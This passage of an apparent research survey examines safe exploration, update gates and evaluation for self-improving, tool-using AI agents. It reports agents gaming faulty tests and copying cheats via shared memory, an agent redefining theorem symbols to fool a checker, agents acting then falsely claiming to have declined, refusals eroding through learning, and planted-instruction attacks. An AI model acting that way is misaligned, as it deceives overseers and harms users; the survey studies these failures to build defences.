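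Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. In a simulation of 100 customer service conversations, the agent stayed safe until about the 60th. Shortly before that, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. The evidence is weak because the researchers used only ten test questions, but a test after the 50th conversation would have found nothing wrong.

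Shao and colleagues tested the tools that agents write by giving eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task led the agent to write a tool, for example to unpack an archive, and the second called for the same tool in a riskier situation, such as unpacking an archive built to overwrite a system file. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks went wrong. In about half of these cases, the tool had a flaw. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent skipped a check that the new situation required. Inspecting each tool when the agent writes it would therefore miss nearly half of the problems.

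Finally, they let a program improve a coding agent's workflow over 20 rounds. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, even though the resulting workflow looked innocuous. The agent made three independent attempts and picked the best. Refusals fell partly because the selection step favored detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request is often the most harmful.

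These figures don't show how often released agents go wrong. The models are old, the researchers designed the memory cases to provoke bad behavior, and several tests measured refusals rather than damage. The before-and-after comparisons are still worrying, because in most of them the agent had learned only from harmless work.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

When agents share a memory, they can all learn to repeat one agent's mistake. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test no correct program could pass. Their instructions forbade them to bypass the tests and told them to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned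 the wrong answer the test expected.

When agents running the main model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Catching cheats only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Agents may have taken the record as permission, but it also showed them a method that worked.

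The weights never changed in these experiments, and the habit didn't always last. Vaid gave some agents a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record. They cheated on it 70% of the time if the first problem had come with an accepted cheat, and 32% of the time if the first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's written notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%. Results also varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

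Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but a similar case began without a planted cheat. Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 open mathematics problems (Import AI, 2026). According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent found it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that the checker accepted a trivial proof. It saved the trick in its memory for future runs. The system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found them and copied the method. Less than 90 minutes after the start, the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

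Vaid recommends that a system label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. For the office agent, this would mean testing a note before any other copy of the agent can read it.

### A statistical gate for updates

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives a rule for deciding which updates to release. The rule allows a new policy only if a lower confidence bound on its performance is at least as high as a chosen baseline, such as the current policy's performance.

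Their method estimates how well the new policy would do from logs of the old one, so nobody has to run the new policy to test it. Let $R(\tau)$ be the score of a recorded session $\tau$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The method reweights each score by how much more or less likely the new policy was to take the same actions:

$$X = R(\tau)\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

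Suppose the office agent's old policy archives a file in 20% of sessions and leaves it in place in the other 80%. Archiving scores 0.9 and leaving the file scores 0.5, so the old policy averages 0.58. A new policy would archive in 60% of sessions, so each archiving session in the log counts three times and each other session counts half. This gives an estimated average of 0.74 for the new policy.

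The gate then allows for chance. In one version of the method, with $m$ sessions, the new policy passes if

$$\bar X - t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt m} \ge \rho_- .$$

Here $\bar X$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reweighted scores, $t$ is a multiplier from Student's t-distribution, $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error and $\rho_-$ is the baseline. With $\delta = 5\%$ and 50 sessions, the left side in the example is about 0.51, so the gate rejects the update. With 400 sessions, it is about 0.66, so the update passes.

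Thomas and colleagues use a fifth of the log to choose a candidate policy, then test it once on the rest. If they tested many candidates on the same data, one might pass by luck.

The guarantee holds only if the environment works the same way in future as it did when the log was made, and if the log records how likely the old policy was to take each action. If the old policy never took an action that the new one favours, the estimate comes out too low. This may make the gate reject a good update, but it won't make it accept a bad one. The t-distribution also requires the average score to be roughly normally distributed. A stricter version drops that requirement but needs more data. In a simulated car task, it needed 900 recorded attempts to approve an improvement.

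Reweighting works badly for long sessions because a few of them determine almost the whole estimate. If the new version of an agent is 10% more likely than the old one to make each of 100 recorded tool calls, that session gets a weight of almost 14,000.

Frequent updates also weaken the guarantee, because the risk of approving a bad policy accumulates. Over $k$ updates, the chance of approving at least one bad policy is at most $k\delta$, where $\delta$ is the limit for a single update. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) gives this limit as a correction to the original paper, which set it too low. With $\delta = 5\%$ and an update every five hours, as with Composer, the limit reaches 100% in about four days.

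### Keeping whatever raises the score

Many self-improving agents use a much cruder gate, which keeps any change that raises the score on a small test set. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule on small models that revised their own prompts, in a setting where no real improvement was available. The models still adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of these didn't improve performance on new problems.

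PACE runs the old and new versions on the same problems and ignores those where both succeed or both fail. It treats each remaining problem as a bet. The new version starts with 1 point, and its score rises by half when only it is right and falls by half when only it is wrong. Eight wins in a row are enough to reach 20 points, but a new version that is no better than the old one has at most a 5% chance of ever getting there. PACE adopted almost nothing when there was nothing to gain, and it found the one real improvement that ZayxShawn hid among other proposals.

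The 5% applies to each proposal separately. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) instead limits the expected share of accepted updates that are unacceptably worse. Its method, TRUST, divides an error budget among the rounds and corrects for reuse of the test data. With TRUST, 2.78% of accepted updates were inferior, compared with 45.59% under the crude rule. Its agents also finished with the highest average gain of the methods tested.

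A gate that rejects every update can also look safe, so *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026) recommends measuring how many useful updates a gate rejects.

These gates rely on average scores, which rare disasters barely affect. Suppose an update raises the office agent's average score from 0.70 to 0.75 but makes the agent delete a customer database once in 10,000 tasks. Scoring that task 0 instead of 1 lowers the average by only 0.0001, so the update could pass any of these gates.

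### The arithmetic of rare harms

A developer can test for rare harm by running the agent many times in a sandbox and counting the trials that cause harm. If each trial has a probability $p$ of harm, the chance that $n$ independent trials are all harmless is $(1-p)^n$, which equals 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. So after $n$ harmless trials, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate of harm is below about $3/n$.

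To rule out a disaster rate above 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 trials without a disaster. If one trial ends in disaster, the developer needs about 47,000 in total. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a service that performs a million tasks a day could cause 100 disasters a day.

An agent with a new version every five hours would need to complete 100 trials a minute to finish 30,000 before the next version, or more than 50 million trials a year. Even then, each version that exceeds the limit has up to a 5% chance of passing. To keep the chance of passing any such version in a year below 5%, the developer would need about 105,000 clean trials per version.

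Trials must be independent and realistic. Running 30 scenarios 1,000 times each reveals little about how the agent will behave in other scenarios. The sandbox must contain something the agent could destroy, and a person or an automated check must detect when the agent destroys it.

A developer who knows which situations are dangerous can run fewer tests by testing only those. Suppose the agent can delete a database only in clean-up jobs, which make up 1 in 1,000 tasks. To keep the overall failure rate below 1 in 10,000 tasks, the developer only has to show that fewer than 1 in 10 clean-up jobs go wrong, which takes about 30 trials without a failure. But this relies on a correct list of dangerous situations, and learning may add new ones.

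### Releasing, limiting and reverting updates

Since no developer can test for everything, it helps to combine several precautions that take less work. Regression tests check that a new version can still do what the old one could, including avoiding past mistakes. They also work for memories. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) describes a test that freezes an agent's memory, removes a single entry and compares results on later tasks with and without it. For the note about deleting old material, those tasks would have to include one involving an old table that the company still needs.

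In a staged release, a small share of users gets the new version first. Suppose a service performs 100,000 tasks a day and a new version causes harm in 1 task in 1,000. It would cause harm 100 times a day if everyone had it. If only 1% of users had it, it would cause harm about once a day, with a 95% chance of at least one incident within three days. A staged release detects harm only after some has occurred, so it suits mistakes that people notice quickly and can reverse. It is also slow for a developer that updates every five hours, which would produce about 14 more versions in those three days.

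Developers can also limit how far an agent may drift from a tested version. Thomas and colleagues do this by mixing the new policy with the original one. With an equal mix, if the original policy takes an action 40% of the time, the mixed policy must take it between 20% and 70% of the time. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) proposes measuring an agent's distance from its tested state and retesting the agent when that distance gets too large.

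A measure that averages over all tasks can miss a rare but serious change in behaviour. If the office agent meets an old but important table once in 10,000 tasks, and its note makes it switch from always keeping the table to always deleting it, its behaviour changes in only 0.01% of tasks.

When an update turns out to be harmful, the developer can reload the previous weights or delete the note. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues suggest "circuit-breakers" that automatically pause or reverse learning when a monitor can no longer predict how the agent will change. But reverting the agent doesn't undo what it has done, and other agents may already have learned from it. In one of Vaid's experiments, a line was added to the shared record saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, but copying fell only from 96% to 68%. Agents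 could still read the cheat in the record, and Vaid suggests testing whether removing it would work better.

### Do evaluations expire?

Companies and government institutes usually test a model before release and assume that the results describe the model people will use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that this assumption fails once a model's weights change during use. In one example, a coding assistant refuses some requests, and users object that they are security professionals. Most of them are telling the truth, so the assistant gradually learns to comply when users object. After six months, the original test results no longer describe how it handles these requests, even though nobody has attacked it. Constant testing may not solve the problem, because a model that learns from everything could also learn to pass the tests.

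The Initiative contrasts weights with memory, where a developer can simply delete a harmful document. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that memory makes testing harder too, because after months of work an agent's memories form long chains of cause and effect that a developer can't easily imitate before release. Shao and colleagues' results suggest that testing an agent without its memories can be badly misleading, since the coding agent went from refusing nearly every harmful request to refusing about half with no change in its weights.

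Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that testing after every update is infeasible when each user's copy learns separately. They propose putting agents through long simulated histories, pausing the learning at intervals to test them, and using the results to train monitors that predict how a live agent will change. They warn that this might fail because two nearly identical agents may diverge quickly, and a harmful pattern may develop along a path that no simulation took.

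The LessWrong post also offers a partial solution. It argues that the risks are much smaller if updates can't move the agent arbitrarily far from the version that evaluators tested, and if the agent stores what it learns as readable text. People or monitoring programs can then inspect each lesson, filter out bad ones and remove the memories if the agent drifts too far. For agents that learn by updating their weights, companies could keep the learning version in-house and release only snapshots that have passed thorough tests.

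If a company releases snapshots of its model and waits for the tests to finish before each release, people use the same model that evaluators tested. Cursor already releases separate versions, so the main difficulty is its five-hour cycle. Text is easier to check than weights, but reading it isn't enough. The summaries that weakened the coding agent's refusals came from ordinary software repairs, and a reviewer looking for dangerous instructions might well have approved them. Developers therefore need to test how an agent behaves with its memories loaded, including on requests unrelated to those memories.

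## Which assumptions hold for tool-using agents

Most methods for safe exploration come from robotics, control theory and statistics, and their guarantees share a few assumptions. For an agent that works through tool calls, some of these assumptions hold better than they do for a robot, and others barely hold.

### Smoothness

SafeOpt's Lipschitz bound and the local generalization that Plaut and colleagues assume both require similar choices to have similar results. Commands often violate this assumption. On a Linux computer, `rm -r old*` deletes the files and subfolders in the current folder whose names start with "old". With one added space, `rm -r old *` deletes nearly everything in the folder. The command `find . -delete` also empties the folder, though it looks quite different from both.

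An agent could measure similarity with text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Suppose the two `rm` commands are 0.01 apart, and one is harmless while the other is certain to cause a catastrophe. Then the constant $L$ must be at least 100. To keep the added risk from reusing an old answer below 1%, the agent would have to reuse answers only from situations within 0.0001 of the current one, so it would treat almost every command as new.

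Researchers don't seem to have tested directly whether the distance between embeddings tracks the difference in consequences for tool calls, but the indirect evidence is discouraging. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of tasks that typically differ in a single detail, such as a name in the instruction, a field in a record or an available tool. The agent should carry out one task in each pair, and decline or ask about the other. The best of 17 models got both right in only 59.5% of pairs. The benchmark doesn't measure how often small changes matter, because it includes only changes chosen to reverse the right answer.

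An instruction's wording also leaves out much of what determines the result. In *GroundAct* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), agents succeeded on 85% to 96% of tasks when the instruction fully specified the action, but on 29% to 53% when whether the action was possible depended on something in the environment that the instruction didn't mention.

Two situations can even look identical and have different consequences. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to cancel "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when there were either one or two reservations in that name. They prove that if everything the agent can read is the same in both cases, the agent is equally likely in each to act before asking a question. The distance between the situations is then zero but the consequences differ, so no value of $L$ is large enough.

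The researchers tested agents on 16 tasks of this kind and varied what the search tool showed. The table gives the share of runs in which agents took the irreversible action.

| Matching records | What the search showed | 36 earlier agents, average | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The record | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two | The first record only | 79% | 93–100% |
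| Two | The first record, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two | The first record, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| Two | The first record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two | Both records | 20% | 0% |

The newest models check a second record when the search result includes a warning that there may be one, but they often miss the same warning in the tool's description. Without a warning, they do no better than older models.

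Describing actions by their effects would restore some smoothness. A preview might show that one `rm` command would delete 3 files and another 4,000, so the two would be far apart. Waghmare and Sufi's reversibility classes also depend on effects and arguments, but assigning them requires knowing the effects. They warn that a database query beginning with SELECT, the usual command for reading, isn't necessarily read-only, because it may call functions that change something. During their review, an AI suggested that a browser search tool changes nothing because it missed an option that writes the output to a file. Baheri and Wei's Markov test can reveal some missing facts, but only those that leave a trace in the logs.

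Some sudden jumps in damage are real, however the actions are described. For example, deleting the first two of three copies of a database does no lasting damage, but deleting the third is a disaster.

Smoothness is a more realistic assumption when a language model only sets numbers for a conventional controller, the arrangement that Du and Chan survey. If the controller's output changes by at most $L_\kappa$ per unit of the setting, an error of size $\delta$ in the setting changes the output by at most $L_\kappa\delta$. The argument also requires large errors by the language model to be rare, so Du and Chan offer it as a template for future proofs.

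### Trustworthy uncertainty

A Gaussian process calculates its uncertainty from data, but developers who want an uncertainty estimate from a language model agent often just ask it how confident it is.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested how well agents predict their own success on simulated household tasks with a limit of 50 steps. At each step, the agent estimated the chance that its action was right and the chance that it would eventually complete the task. In the first ten steps, Qwen3.5-9B underestimated its chance of completing the task by about 12 percentage points. In the last ten, it overestimated it by 42 points. Llama-3.1-8B overestimated its chance by 30 points early on and by 83 points at the end. Runs that continue into the last ten steps usually fail, and the agents' estimates didn't account for this.

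The agents' average confidence in their first mistaken action was about 85%. After that mistake, only 10% of runs succeeded with Qwen and 8% with Llama. An office agent that asked for help only when its confidence fell below 80% would often make such a mistake without asking.

A monitor would have predicted success or failure better by counting an agent's steps than by using the agent's stated forecasts. The usual measure of such predictions is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. Qwen's forecasts had an AUROC of 0.53 and Llama's 0.29, so Llama tended to be more confident when it was going to fail. A simple formula based only on the number of steps taken reached 0.76 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama.

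Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model than the small Qwen and Llama models, was still about 25 points overconfident in the early steps of a question-answering test. This is weak evidence about long tasks because Gemini took fewer than three steps per question on average.

Knowing the error rate of every step wouldn't be enough either, because mistakes cluster in the same runs. Multiplying Qwen's success rates over the first 20 steps gives a 49% chance of making no wrong move, but 62% of runs made none.

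Training can make an agent's stated confidence more accurate. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model for stating confidence that matched the task's eventual outcome. On recorded runs, AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. In live training, the average gap between stated confidence and success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) instead estimates reliability from the whole run, including how the model's confidence changes from step to step.

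Both approaches predict whether the agent will complete its task, but not whether it will cause harm. For example, an agent may be rightly confident that it can free up disk space by deleting the only backup.

### Recognizing irreversible actions in time

Liu and colleagues' benchmark includes tasks that change something and tasks that only produce a report. Agents refused the tasks they should have declined at almost the same rate in both groups, 63.0% for tasks that change something and 62.0% for tasks that only produce a report.

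Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. When the warning sign appeared during the task, 74% of failures came after the agent had seen it.

These models date from spring 2026 or earlier. The newest models' results in Zhao and colleagues' tests suggest that models have become better at recognizing trouble, at least when a search result contains a clear sign of it.

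Telling agents that they can undo an action can also make them less cautious. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier agents a tool for restoring records, those that had previously held back acted more often. Twelve agents acted after the search counted a second record, and 11 of them told the user about the doubt in no more than half of those runs.

### A known safe start

Software agents have an advantage over robots, whose first movement can break something. An office agent can search and read before it changes anything, and engineers can give it a sandbox. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gives agents separate actions for inspecting the world and for changing it in its test.

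Even an agent that only reads web pages can cause harm, because its requests can send out private data and the pages can contain an attacker's instructions. Sandboxes can fail to contain an agent, as ROME's did. An agent that starts with modest permissions may also gain more, as the PocketOS agent did when it found an access key.

The larger difficulty is getting from a safe start to useful work. However long an agent has been reading, its first live change is outside the set of actions it has evidence about. For example, a thousand searches give it almost no evidence about whether a merge will lose records.

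Even a routine change is safe only if it affects the right record. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and zip code to a standard test of retail agents. When the search returned this customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. They then replaced the search with one that requires the customer's street and returns an account only if the street matches. For customers who knew their street and answered truthfully, agents completed about as many tasks as they did without the second customer.

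### Observable harm

A collision is immediately obvious, but a leaked password may cause no visible damage until someone uses it months later, and a company may never find out that a competitor has read its salary list.

Delayed harm undermines every method that learns from failures or counts them. PAINT needs a person to label dead ends, and SAFE-BOCP becomes more cautious only after a violation is detected. Suppose the office agent merges ten pairs of tables a day, one merge in 50 corrupts some records, and nobody notices for 90 days. By then the agent has done 900 merges, and all of them appear as successes in the log even though about 18 corrupted records.

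Ding and colleagues point out that the benchmarks they reviewed count a payment or deletion as correct if it satisfies the task, even if the information that justified it later turns out to be out of date. None of these benchmarks checks whether the agent recorded how to reverse the action.

An agent's own account of what it did can also hide harm. In 115 of the runs where the agent should have declined (about 2.6%), Liu and colleagues found that it acted anyway and then claimed to have held back. With GPT-5.1, this happened in about one in ten of the runs that involved changing something.

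With Plaut and colleagues' algorithms, the agent doesn't need to see the harm, because it learns from its mentor's answers. Companies can also detect some harm sooner. Software can compare record counts and account totals before and after a merge. A fake password stored among the real ones can set off an alarm when someone tries it. These checks catch only the kinds of harm that someone anticipated.

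### A stable environment

Many guarantees assume that the future resembles the data. SafeOpt assumes that the function it measures stays the same, and KnowNo assumes that new scenarios come from the same distribution as its examples. Baheri and Wei assume that tools respond as they did in the logs.

A software update can break all of these assumptions. If an airline changed its search tool to return only the first match, with no warning, the newest models in Zhao and colleagues' tests would go from never acting to acting in at least 93% of runs, even though the models themselves had not changed.

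Agents can learn to cope with some changes. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated household after moving objects, altering the conditions for using them and adding distracting items. An agent trained only to complete tasks did much worse after these changes. Performance fell less for an agent that had also practised exploring, especially when it could look around before starting.

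Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* that an agent's teammates may also be learning, so a record of which ones gave good answers last week can go out of date. The cheating that spread through Vaid's teams is an example of teammates changing for the worse.

Attackers are more dangerous than random failures because they search for the rare input that works, so an average failure rate measured on ordinary requests is a poor guide to the risk they pose. In the recordings that Waghmare and Sufi replayed, instructions planted by an attacker succeeded in 47 of 949 runs, or about 5%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 at that rate would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

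The guarantees fail under different conditions. Baheri and Wei's certificate still applies if the agent obeys planted instructions, but not if a tool has changed since the logs were recorded. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm can handle changing situations but not a changing mentor policy, so an answer stored before the policy changes may be dangerous afterwards.

An office agent could adapt the method used by Fisac and colleagues' drone, comparing the results of its tool calls with its predictions and switching to a fallback action when they stop matching. This helps only if the first unexpected result does little damage. Companies can also keep old versions of tools in place until they have tested the new ones.

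### A safe way to stop

Halting is usually safe in software because files stay as they are. The exceptions are jobs that are dangerous to leave half-finished, such as moving a database. If an agent charges a customer's card and stops before recording the order, the customer has paid for something the shop has no record of. If the agent starts again, it may charge the card twice. An agent that cancels a flight and then finds no seat on the next one leaves the traveller without a flight.

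Stopping can also leave a duty undone. For example, an agent might reasonably switch off a server's alarms for maintenance, then halt before switching them back on. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) proposes guard models that look for such unfulfilled obligations.

Undoing an action may not restore the unfinished state that preceded it either. Waghmare and Sufi made a Git commit during an unfinished merge. When they undid the commit with the documented command, Git did not restore all of the merge's state.

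Even when stopping is safe, agents often handle it badly. In 17.8% of the runs where they should have declined, Liu and colleagues' agents did nothing harmful but never made clear that they were declining, so a user might have assumed the job was done. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, language model systems rarely recognized that a goal was impossible, although they almost never gave up on a possible one.

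Machines sometimes need a different fallback. Du and Chan describe systems in which the controller keeps its last setting if a call to the language model fails. This works as long as that setting still suits the conditions.

For office work, the best replacement is often a database transaction. When several companies' systems are involved, an agent changing a flight booking can at least check that the new flight has a free seat before cancelling the old one. A filter could also block the agent from starting a risky sequence of actions unless there is a tested way to finish or reverse it, much as model predictive shielding does for a car.

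### Directed exploration

A language model agent that decides what to investigate may stop exploring too early. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) cites work from 2024 that found language models didn't explore reliably without substantial help.

Choi and colleagues found the same weakness in GPT-5. An agent had to pass each of 50 arithmetic questions to one of two helpers. One helper answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. Over 30 repetitions, GPT-4, GPT-5 and a small Qwen model tended to pick one helper within a few rounds and stay with it, whether or not it was the better one.

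The task is a little unfair, because even someone who tried each helper 25 times would have about a 28% chance of seeing the worse one do at least as well as the better one. Always choosing the worse one also loses only five correct answers on average. But the models settled on a helper long before they had that much evidence. In the paper's larger experiments, telling models to balance exploring with using what they knew often worked less well than picking helpers at random. An algorithm that added a bonus to the scores of uncertain options did better.

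Ordinary training to complete tasks can make agents worse at exploring. Ye and colleagues put agents in three simulated environments without a task, gave them up to 100 steps to explore, and measured what share of the important places, objects and possible actions they discovered. Qwen3-4B found 28.5% before this training and 18.8% afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5%.

Rewarding exploration during training raised Qwen3-4B's success rate to 77.2%, from 73.9% with training on tasks alone. The rate rose to 79.5% when the agent could also explore before each task. Poor exploration was worse than none because it filled the agent's notes with useless information.

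The best models have since improved greatly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games in which an agent has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. To get full marks, it must finish every level in no more moves than a human baseline. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score for a frontier model was 0.51% in March 2026 and 7.78% in July. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% in a setup that let it carry forward its own notes, and 99.9% in one that also preserved its earlier reasoning. It used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels.

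The software around the model accounts for much of this. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. Zeng and colleagues reached about 99% on the public games with Claude models by having them write each game's rules as a program, check it against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. Some of the older failures may therefore be due as much to how researchers ran the models as to the models' abilities.

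An office agent could use the same approach to predict what "compact" will do and check the prediction on a copy. But the games penalize only wasted moves, and nothing of value breaks, so they don't show whether an agent that is very good at learning by experiment would avoid experimenting on a live database.

### The assumptions side by side

| Assumption | Methods that need it | How far it holds for tool-using agents | What could replace it |
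|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | SafeOpt, LoSBO, mentor algorithms based on similarity, Lyapunov checks on a grid | Often for numeric settings, poorly for commands | Previews, descriptions by effect, lists of possible outcomes |
| Trustworthy uncertainty | SafeOpt, reachability with learned models, learned safety critics | Poorly for the confidence that agents state, especially late in long tasks | Training on outcomes, calibration on fresh examples, fixed rules for when to ask |
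| A known safe start | SafeOpt, Lyapunov-based learning, most safety filters | Well for reading and sandboxes, less well for the first live change | Narrow permissions, identity checks, first changes that someone can reverse |
| Observable harm | PAINT, SAFE-BOCP, safety critics, staged releases | Well for crashes, poorly for leaks and corrupted records | Automatic comparison of records, decoy passwords, learning from a mentor's choices |
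| A stable environment | SafeOpt, KnowNo, gates and certificates based on logs | Only until tools or other agents change, and not against attackers | Worst-case limits, retesting after updates, a fallback when predictions fail |
| A safe way to stop | Filters that halt, agents that wait for help | Usually, but not in the middle of a payment, migration or rebooking | Transactions, or a tested way to finish or reverse the job |
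| Directed exploration | Any method that lets the agent choose its own experiments | Very well for the best models in games, unproven where experiments can do damage | An algorithm that chooses what to try, or a separate read-only phase |
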